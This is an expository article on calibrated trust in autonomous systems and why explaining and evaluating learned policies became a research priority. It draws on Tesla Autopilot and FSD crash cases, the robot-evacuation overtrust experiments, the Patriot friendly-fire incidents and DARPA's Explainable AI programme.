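# Appropriate trust in autonomous systems: why evaluating and explaining what they do became a priority

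## What does it mean to trust an autonomous system appropriately?

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control. Aircraft autopilots, warehouse robots and self-driving cars are examples. People who use or supervise such a system have to judge when to let it act and when to step in, usually without knowing much about how it works. Appropriate trust, or calibrated trust, is trust that matches what the system can do in a given situation.

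Consider a driver using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and controls the car's speed while she watches the road. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual requires her to stay attentive and be ready to take over at all times, and a camera in the cabin monitors whether she does. The technology site TechSpot notes that this is still Level 2 driver assistance, which means the driver is responsible for the car even while the software drives it. Suppose the car drives well for forty minutes, then the road turns west and glare from the low sun floods the cameras. She has to decide whether to take the wheel.

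*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation summary from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers nine crashes in conditions like these, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene. The investigation was still open at that point, and the defect was only alleged. A driver may have trusted the car as much as it deserved ten minutes before the crash, but that same level of trust was too high once the system was impaired.

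### Policies, and why nobody can read a learned one

The car has to choose an action in each situation, and the rule it follows is called a policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The situation is a state $s$. A policy $\pi$ either picks one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, or gives each available action a probability, $\pi(a|s)$. For a car, the state might include the camera images and the current speed, and the actions would be amounts of steering, throttle and brake.

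Some policies are easy to read. One might include the rule "If the gap to the car ahead falls below two seconds, brake", which a driver could check against her own judgement before setting off. Researchers can also train agents whose policies take the form of rules, decision trees or equations. For problems with very many states, though, engineers often use a neural network instead. A network is a long chain of arithmetic with numerical weights that are adjusted during training, and an engineer usually can't point to a single weight as the rule for pedestrians. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes networks for driving and robotic manipulation that map raw inputs, such as images, directly to a distribution over actions.

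Checking such a policy case by case is also infeasible. A ten-by-ten image whose pixels are each black or white has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$, and a car's camera produces far larger images in colour.

People can evaluate a policy or explain it. Policy evaluation means estimating how well a policy will perform and where it will fail. In reinforcement learning, expected performance has an exact definition. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in that state and then follows $\pi$. Policy explanation is information that helps a person understand or predict what a policy does and why. It may concern the whole policy, one stretch of behaviour or a single action.

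Huang and colleagues use an example to separate evaluation from explanation. Suppose a passenger learns that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. This evaluation is reassuring, but she still cannot tell which situations the car is unable to handle. Now suppose someone shows her the situations in which the policy treats stopping as essential: red lights, pedestrians on a crosswalk, and empty crosswalks. Such situations, where the choice of action matters much more than usual to the outcome, are called critical states. Including empty crosswalks is plainly an error, and she might refuse the ride because of it. If she does ride, she has a reason to be ready to brake for a pedestrian who crosses where there is no crosswalk, since the set includes no such case. She cannot learn from the pictures how often the car fails, so she would still want the mileage figures.

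### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a quality of the thing trusted or the act of depending on it. Research on automation separates these meanings. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help her reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the action itself. Lee and See object that these definitions hide the other factors that affect what people do. In their account, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if workload, time and circumstances allow.

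Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that would justify trusting it, such as reliability and safety. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, adds a condition about the system's users. It defines a system as trustworthy if it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids harm when people use it correctly, and if the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. Tate argues that a self-driving car that sometimes needs its operator to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time. By that standard, a warning that arrives just before impact counts against the car and can't be blamed only on the driver. Tate also wants someone to make the case for trustworthiness explicitly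 in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use.

Reliance is observable behaviour, such as accepting a system's output or leaving it in charge. It often accompanies trust, but a person can have either without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may not trust a system highly and still have to rely on it. One example is the Cybercab, which Tesla began to deploy commercially in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), it has no conventional steering wheel or brake pedal. A passenger who distrusts the car but has no other way home relies on it completely once it moves off. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but do not have time to switch it on.

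Reliance can change while the machine stays the same. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, because operators who never practise cannot be sure they will be able to take over when they must, and a job of pure monitoring lowers their status. An observer who saw only that the operators had switched to manual would therefore learn little about what they thought of the automatic controller.

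Appropriate reliance needs a definition separate from that of appropriate trust. It means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Appropriate trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

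### Calibration, resolution and specificity

When does trust match a system's capability? Lee and See split the question into parts, and their vocabulary is still the usual one.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Trust exceeds capability above the line (overtrust) and falls short of it below the line (undertrust, which they call "distrust"). A driver who expects her car to cope with dense fog, when it cannot, overtrusts it.

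Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the system can do brings only a small change in trust. Suppose that trust and capability are both measured from 0 to 1, and that an old version of the driving software has a capability of 0.45 and a new one 0.95. A driver who trusts each version at 0.7 is right on average, since 0.7 is the mean of the two capabilities, but she overtrusts the old version by 0.25 and undertrusts the new one by 0.25.

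Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to, and it can be functional or temporal. High functional specificity means that a person trusts a system's particular functions and modes to different degrees. For example, the section of Tesla's owner's manual titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists narrow roads with oncoming cars, construction zones and complex intersections among the places where the driver may have to intervene. A driver with functionally specific trust relaxes a little on the open freeway but keeps her hands ready in a construction zone. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies the same idea to lawyers who use AI to draft documents. A duty to verify output in proportion to the tool and the task presupposes that the lawyer knows where the tool is weak on each task.

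Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. A driver's trust could be well calibrated to her car's performance over a year but badly wrong for the next ten seconds, when the low sun shines into its cameras. She can see the glare but not how it affects the cameras, so without a timely warning she has to guess. Poor temporal specificity is therefore not always the person's fault.

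Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Evaluation mostly supplies information about performance, and explanation about process. Information about purpose depends on whether the designers' intent reaches the user, and a product's name can obscure that intent. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports critics' complaint that the name "Full Self-Driving" has lulled drivers into handing over full control. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself. Lee and See add that trust can be fragile when it rests on only one of these kinds of information, and forty minutes of smooth driving provide information only about performance.

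Not all researchers define appropriate trust this way. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition. Some researchers compare a system's perceived performance with its actual performance, and others use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" almost interchangeably. The disagreement matters most when someone tries to measure trust.

### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust and undertrust are attitudes. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the corresponding failures of behaviour their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The crew did not intervene when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.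 They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. The arithmetic is unforgiving. Imagine an alarm that catches 99% of real hazards and goes off in only 1% of safe moments, and let a hazard be present in one moment out of a thousand. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is then

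$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09.$$

About ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who starts to ignore them is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will also ignore the real one.

Parasuraman and Riley describe a further category, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without considering how this will affect human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, because people are left with whatever duties were not automated.

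### From control rooms to learned policies

Bainbridge examined those left-over duties in 1983, mostly in industrial process plants, where designers automated the tasks they could and left operators to monitor the result and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge saw that operators lose manual skill without practice, yet they usually have to take over when the process is misbehaving and needs more skill than normal. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also called it an impossible task for operators to check a computer's decisions in real time if managers installed it because it decides better and faster than a person.

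One remedy in the paper anticipates later work on explanation. Bainbridge argued that if a human must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed the human can follow, even when that is not the most efficient way.

Bainbridge wrote more about skill and attention than about trust. In 1987 Muir focused on trust and proposed a model of how it develops between people and machines and how users of decision aids might calibrate it. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, still cites Muir for the ideal in which a user's trust corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported experiments relating operators' use of automation to their trust in it and to their self-confidence, which helps explain why two people with the same opinion of a machine may use it differently.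 After Lee and See's 2004 synthesis, researchers asked the same questions about robots.

Bainbridge could write of a computer "following its rules" because engineers had specified the rules, so someone knew what they were, even if the operators did not. Deep reinforcement learning, which took off in the mid-2010s with systems such as the Deep Q-Network of 2015, produces policies that no engineer wrote, so the people who build these systems now share the operators' difficulty in understanding how they work.

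## Why should trust match reliability rather than be as high as possible?

The case for appropriate trust is that more trust in an autonomous system helps only up to a point, which differs from one situation to the next. Companies that sell autonomous systems and commanders who deploy them have reason to want people to trust the systems, since even a good one is useless while it is switched off. The argument for matching trust to reliability has four premises.

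1. An autonomous system's chance of failing varies with the situation.
2. When it fails and nobody has stepped in, somebody bears a cost.
3. Stepping in has a cost as well. It takes effort and attention, and the person may do the job worse than the system would have done it.
4. People usually cannot work out in full what the system will do, so their trust in it influences whether they step in.

So people do best when they trust the system where it is unlikely to fail and doubt it elsewhere. They will suffer failures they could have prevented if they trust it everywhere, and will do work they could have left to the machine if they never trust it.

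The fourth premise is Lee and See's claim that trust guides reliance when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding impractical. An engineer who could compute exactly what the software would do next would not need to trust it.

The argument can also take the form of a decision rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the system fails in the situation at hand, $F$ the cost of a failure that nobody prevents, and $I$ the cost of stepping in. If the person leaves the system alone, her expected cost is $pF$. If she steps in, and this always prevents the failure, she pays $I$. So she should step in when

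$$pF > I, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{I}{F}.$$

Her trust concerns only $p$. The two costs depend on her circumstances, so two drivers who trust the same car equally may be right to act differently if one is on an empty test track and the other is outside a school.

Stepping in does not always work. If it prevents the failure with probability $e$, she should step in when $epF > I$. When a warning comes a second before impact, $e$ is close to zero, so the outcome depends mostly on her earlier decision about whether to keep watching the road.

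### A worked example

Suppose that stepping in means a loss of 1 and always prevents the failure, and that an unprevented failure means a loss of 20. The threshold for stepping in is then a failure probability of 1/20, or 5%. Out of 1,000 situations, 900 are ordinary and 100 are hard. If no one steps in, the system fails in 2% of the ordinary situations, or 18 times, and in 30% of the hard ones, or 30 times.

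| What the person does | Times she steps in | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts | 0 | 48 | 960 |
| Never trusts | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Trusts only in ordinary situations | 100 | 18 | 460 |
| Trusts only in hard situations | 900 | 30 | 1,500 |

The average failure rate is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. A person who knows only this figure will always trust the system, because the rate is below 5%. Her estimate of its reliability is exactly right, yet her total cost is 960, when trusting the system only in ordinary situations would have cost 460. If the system failed in 33 of the hard situations instead of 30, the average would rise to 5.1%, and the same reasoning would lead her to step in every time, at a cost of 1,000. Trusting it only in ordinary situations would still cost 460.

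Matching trust to an average is therefore not enough. In Lee and See's vocabulary, her trust is well calibrated overall but lacks specificity.

Knowing which situations are hard can help slightly more than halving the system's failure rate. Suppose engineers halve the rate everywhere, to 1% in ordinary situations and 15% in hard ones, while the person still knows only the average. She always trusts the system, it fails 24 times, and her total loss is 480. She would have lost slightly less with the old system and a reliable way to tell which situations were hard. This advantage depends on how accurately she can sort them. If she recognises only 80 of the 100 hard situations and mistakes 45 of the 900 ordinary ones for hard, her total loss is 587. That is more than the 480 with the improved system, but well below the 960 from always trusting the old one.

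These numbers are invented, and others would give a less striking result. For example, if the failure rate is below the threshold in both kinds of situation, she gains nothing by telling them apart and should trust the system in both.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in April 2019 that with self-driving cars, by the next year at the latest, "having a human intervene will decrease safety". He compared the cars to elevators, which once had human operators and are now safer without them. The remarks appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, *Benavides v. Tesla*. The reasoning is valid, because a person should leave a system alone when intervening does more harm than good. But that much trust is appropriate only if the system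 is in fact extremely reliable.

### Evidence of overtrust

The crash happened two days after Musk spoke. George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which combined adaptive cruise control with automatic lane-centring. The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to the court's order, the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off, with a visual alert, about 1.65 seconds before the car hit the Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

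McGee testified that he knew the car would not stop at signs or traffic lights and that driving safely was his responsibility. He also testified that he believed that if there was a parked car, the Tesla "would stop and not hit it". The two sides disputed what he had expected. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode it with the accelerator. If he expected it to brake anyway, he had not adjusted his trust to a change in what the car could do.

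He also had a bad record with Autopilot, with 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of ownership. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. The order notes that Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. It also cites NHTSA's view that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to think the automation is more capable than it is, and to trust it too much.

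Some evidence points the other way. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The expert who blamed McGee's confusion about Autopilot had no study showing that the name confused users. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

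The judge let the case go to trial. She wrote that McGee's admission that he was not driving safely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly given his testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who was not a defendant. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla owed its share, and $200 million in punitive damages (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In November, Tesla asked an appeals court to vacate it, blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

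A verdict divides legal responsibility, but it can't establish whether McGee overtrusted the car or knew the risk and took it. An experiment can better isolate overtrust, because the researchers control what people have seen the machine do.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, ran such an experiment with a mock fire. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and did not tell them the study's true purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room. The volunteers then filled in a survey behind a closed door while artificial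 smoke spread through the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, though half of them had seen it make mistakes minutes before. Another 16 people took part in exploratory trials with more blatant failures. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and in some trials the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way. According to Robinette in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must all have been among the 16, so even in the exploratory trials 11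 people followed the robot.

Under the decision rule, most of these people should have ignored the robot. Using a familiar exit takes little effort and being trapped in a fire could kill them, so even a small chance that the robot is wrong would justify leaving without it. But they had some excuse, because the hallway they had come through was full of smoke, and they might reasonably have supposed that a purpose-built rescue robot had information about the fire that they lacked. Volunteers may also assume that researchers will not let them come to harm.

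The setting seems to have mattered a lot. The institute notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that people saw the robot as an authority figure when under time pressure. In a later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm also surprised people, and about 95% of them followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit. Following a robot is a mistake only if the robot is wrong, so this result is better evidence that people readily follow robots than that they overtrust them.

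*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a largely personal account of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more cluttered and misidentification is considerably more likely. Hesitation is also more dangerous in a nuclear attack, when a moment's delay could lose a city. The same automatic logic could therefore deserve nearly complete trust in Safeguard and much less in Patriot.

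The Army first advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was very pleased with it afterward. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army later cut training and put less experienced crews at the controls, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq it held that crews should trust the system without question.

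In that invasion, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley counts these as two of the system's 11 ballistic missile engagements. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Commanders then kept launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference later produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

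The general who asked for an Army study of the incidents complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley agrees, though he writes as someone whose warnings the Army had ignored. The F-18 case fits this diagnosis less well, because part of the problem was that the officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley also stresses that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Much of the overtrust was the Army's, and a more sceptical operator would have had to act against her training.

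### Evidence of undertrust

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Units often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of combat. Luckily, no more missiles came, but if they had, the units might have been unable to defend themselves. Hawley also argues that operators who control the system too tightly could be overwhelmed when many missiles attack at once.

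Undertrust is harder to document than overtrust because it seldom causes accidents that would prompt an investigation. When a person needlessly does a job by hand, the job usually gets done, and nobody investigates the wasted effort. The waste can still be large. In the worked example, stepping in every time across the 900 ordinary situations costs 900, whereas leaving the system alone costs 360.

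In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three laboratory studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, helped by an automated aid that indicated whether a soldier was present. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

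The students had little at stake in the laboratory, and professional radar operators might have reacted more or less strongly. In both this experiment and the mock fire, people watched a machine make mistakes. The students reacted too strongly, while the volunteers in the mock fire hardly reacted at all. Raising everyone's trust would have helped the students but endangered the volunteers, and lowering it would have done the reverse.

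### Objections to trust as a goal

Some critics think trust is the wrong goal, whatever its level. Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), argues that nobody can trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises, and a machine is not a person's peer. Bryson adds that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build a system so that people know how likely it is to perform its task and its makers or operators answer for any damage. Societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, Bryson points out, although the minds of the people inside them are far more inscrutable than any deliberately built machine. Bryson thinks firms should keep logs of how they develop and test software, and should be liable if they cannot show that they took due care. Treating an AI system as responsible itself, Bryson warns, would give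 companies "the ultimate shell company".

Part of this disagreement is about the word "trust". Lee and See's definition doesn't involve promises, and a reader who dislikes the term could restate the whole argument in terms of expected failure. Bryson even asks for the probability that the system will do its job, which is the quantity the decision rule uses.

The concern about accountability is more substantial. Talk of users' trust can make an accident look like the user's failing, which is in a company's interest. After the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla maintained that the driver, McGee, was solely at fault, Straight Arrow News reported in *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. Liability gives makers a reason to test their systems and warn people about the limits, but it doesn't help a driver decide whether to take the wheel now. The verdict came more than six years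 after the crash. A person at the controls needs appropriate trust even if the law has settled who is accountable.

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have taken calibrated trust from industrial control rooms, where it worked, and applied it to medicine, law, finance and personal advice, where its assumptions may not hold. Their argument relies on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the possible states, options and consequences are all known, even if some of the probabilities are not. In a large-world problem, some of the states, options or consequences are unknown and cannot be found out.

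Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust matched the tool's reliability, but that is very little evidence that she decided well. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

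According to the paper, calibration requires three things that large-world problems lack. Somebody must know which outputs are correct. The standard of correctness must stay fixed, but advice from an AI can change what its user wants. The goals and options must also be settled in advance, although working them out is often the hardest part of a decision. The paper argues that a focus on trust hinders two-way alignment between people and AI, because research that considers only whether a person should accept the machine's answer neglects how people and machines could work out together what the question is.

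A defender of calibrated trust could answer that the hiker's trust was not specific enough, because she should have trusted the tool about distance but not about safety. Benk and Sokol would presumably reply that this is easy to say once someone has identified safety as what mattered, and that she needed help identifying it. They seem right. The worked example above is entirely a small-world problem, with two known kinds of situation and fixed costs.

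But the paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Benk and Sokol call calibration valuable for well-specified problems and say explicitly that they do not consider trust irrelevant. Many of the decisions people face with autonomous systems are fairly well specified. Nobody disputes that hitting a parked car or shooting down a friendly aircraft is a failure. The person in charge must also either leave the system running or intervene, and it keeps acting while she reflects on her goals. The objection is stronger for a software agent that takes on open-ended work for someone who has not yet decided what a good result would be. In that case, there may be no agreed definition of failure, and so no definite failure rate for trust to match.

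Matching trust to reliability is also hard in practice because, even where failure is well defined, hardly anyone knows how often it happens. A driver does not know her car's failure rate in low sun, and the next software update may change it.

For many decisions she doesn't need the number. She needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. In the worked example, the failure rate in hard situations is six times the threshold, so an estimate could be badly wrong and still lead to the right choice. She can also act sensibly when she is unsure what kind of situation she is in. If $q$ is her probability that it is an ordinary one, she should leave the system alone only when

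$$0.02q + 0.30(1-q) < 0.05, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{0.25}{0.28} \approx 0.89.$$

Since 90% of situations are ordinary, a person with no other information only just meets this threshold. Almost any sign of trouble, such as glare or an unfamiliar road layout, would be enough reason to step in. So uncertainty about reliability is not a reason to trust the system more, and it usually favours caution when failures do much more harm than interventions.

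The worry is more serious when failures are catastrophic. If a failure does 100,000 times as much harm as stepping in, the threshold for stepping in is a failure rate of one in 100,000, and it takes an enormous number of trials to tell a system just below that threshold from one just above it. Field experience may not help much either. If we treat Patriot's 11 engagements as a random sample, its two shootdowns are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52% (a 95% confidence interval), which is too wide a range for any crew to have calibrated its trust. Somebody has to test the system deliberately, in both ordinary and hard situations, and give its operators the results in a form they can use.

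## Why did researchers and funding agencies make explanation and evaluation a priority?

Government agencies in the United States and Britain have paid for a good deal of the research on how to test autonomous systems and how to tell operators what the tests found. Some agencies wanted people to trust these systems more, while others wanted people's trust to be more accurate, which can mean trusting a system less.

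### The reasons the agencies gave

Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps that they could show to users. In their 2019 progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha, who helped run the programme, recall that users needed more than a summary of a program's inner workings. Early programs also handled the complexity of the real world badly. Machine learning handled it much better but produced models that people could not interpret.

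The problem persists in newer models. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes today's most advanced systems as black boxes that even their developers do not fully understand. It argues for more research on interpretability, which seeks to explain why AI systems do what they do in terms a person can follow.

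Armed forces had a more specific worry, which was whether operators understood autonomous systems well enough to decide when to use them. An operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route has to decide whether to send it again, perhaps over different ground. Gunning and Aha argue that to decide well, she needs to understand how the vehicle makes decisions. Patriot crews faced a similar problem in 2003. In a short synopsis, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), the Pentagon's operational testing office also argued that future warfighters will need explanations to trust their machines appropriately, and that machines that cannot supply them will be less effective.

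A further reason was accountability, since investigators want to know what caused an accident. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of research workshops, calls the ability to trace a failure to its root cause critical. Tracing is easier when a policy always takes the same action in the same state, because investigators can recreate the state and watch the system repeat the mistake. If the policy chooses its action partly at random, a replay may turn out differently, so investigators would also need a record of the choice. The report concedes that engineers may sometimes want a system that takes calculated risks to perform better.

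Agencies also worried that the public and their own staff would reject the technology. The FAS memo quotes the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan US body, which warned that if AI systems often fail or do unpredictable damage, leaders and operators will not use them, and Congress and the public will not support them. Rejecting such systems would be sensible, so the warning is a reason to build better ones, and to campaign for more trust only if the systems already deserve it.

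### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began planning its Explainable AI programme, or XAI, in 2015. It spent a year surveying researchers, called for proposals in August 2016, and funded the work from May 2017 until 2021.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a presentation by the first manager of DARPA's programme, lists questions that a user might ask a machine, including "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" DARPA wanted systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". According to Gunning and Aha, evaluators were to judge whether trust was appropriate by measuring whether a user knew when to trust the system's recommendations and decisions and when not to.

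One of the two problem areas DARPA chose was data analytics, where a system classifies events in large amounts of video, images and text, and recommends some of them to an intelligence analyst. The system might label a clip "two trucks performing a loading activity". Such systems raise many false alarms, and the analyst must decide which items to report and which to pursue.

The other area was autonomy, where a system learns a policy by reinforcement learning and carries out simulated missions, for example with a drone. Afterwards it explains its behaviour in a review, and the operator decides which tasks to delegate next time. An explanation that takes ten minutes to absorb might help the operator a great deal, but it would be useless to the driver with the sun in her car's cameras, who has seconds to decide whether to take the wheel.

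The programme started from the assumption that performance and explainability pull against each other. Gunning's presentation includes a chart on which deep neural networks perform best and are hardest to explain, while decision trees are the reverse. The chart is labelled "notional", so it shows the programme's expectation and not a set of measurements. DARPA hoped to improve the trade-off in three ways:

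- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to put the first one's decisions into words.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can read from the start, such as a list of rules.
- Model induction treats the finished model as a black box. Researchers vary its inputs, watch its outputs, and fit a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

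Of the eleven teams that developed explainable systems, five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. The six working on autonomy had to explain policies. PARC, a research company, built an interface for a simulated drone that traced its mission on a map and divided the flight into segments, each with its own explanation. Another PARC interface let users examine what the drone was competent to do and predict how it would perform. Charles River Analytics, also a research company, experimented on trained agents by systematically adding and removing concepts a person would recognise, to see which changed the agents' behaviour. The Berkeley team's contributions included Huang and colleagues' work on critical states.

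A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It proposed that an explanation changes the user's mental model, or her idea of how the system works, and that a better mental model improves her performance. At first she may simply trust or mistrust the system, but as she explores what it does, especially in borderline cases, she learns to trust it appropriately and so to use it appropriately. Each of these steps can fail. For example, a user may be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand how the system works. The programme therefore measured several of the steps separately.

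### How the teams tested explanations on people

Gunning and Aha thought that explanations had to be tested with human subjects, because their purpose is to help people. The evaluator, the US Naval Research Laboratory, gave the teams a framework with four experimental conditions.

| Condition | What the user works with |
|---|---|
| Without explanation | The new explainable system, with its explanations hidden |
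| With explanation | The same system, explaining every decision or action |
| Partial explanation | The same system, with some parts of the explanations removed |
| Control | A state-of-the-art system that was not built to be explainable |

All four are needed. Suppose a team compared only the explainable system with the conventional one, and users did better with the explainable one. The explanations might have helped, or the new system might have been more accurate. The team could separate these possibilities by hiding the explanations while keeping the system the same, and could learn which parts of the explanations matter by removing only some of them.

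In each condition, the teams could measure how satisfied users were, how well users predicted the system's behaviour in new situations, how well they did the task, and whether they relied on the system at the right times. Researchers across the programme ran studies with about 12,700 participants.

### What the programme found

Matt Turek took over from Gunning in 2019. His July 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, gives the main lessons from the user studies. People preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that did not. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could hinder them. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

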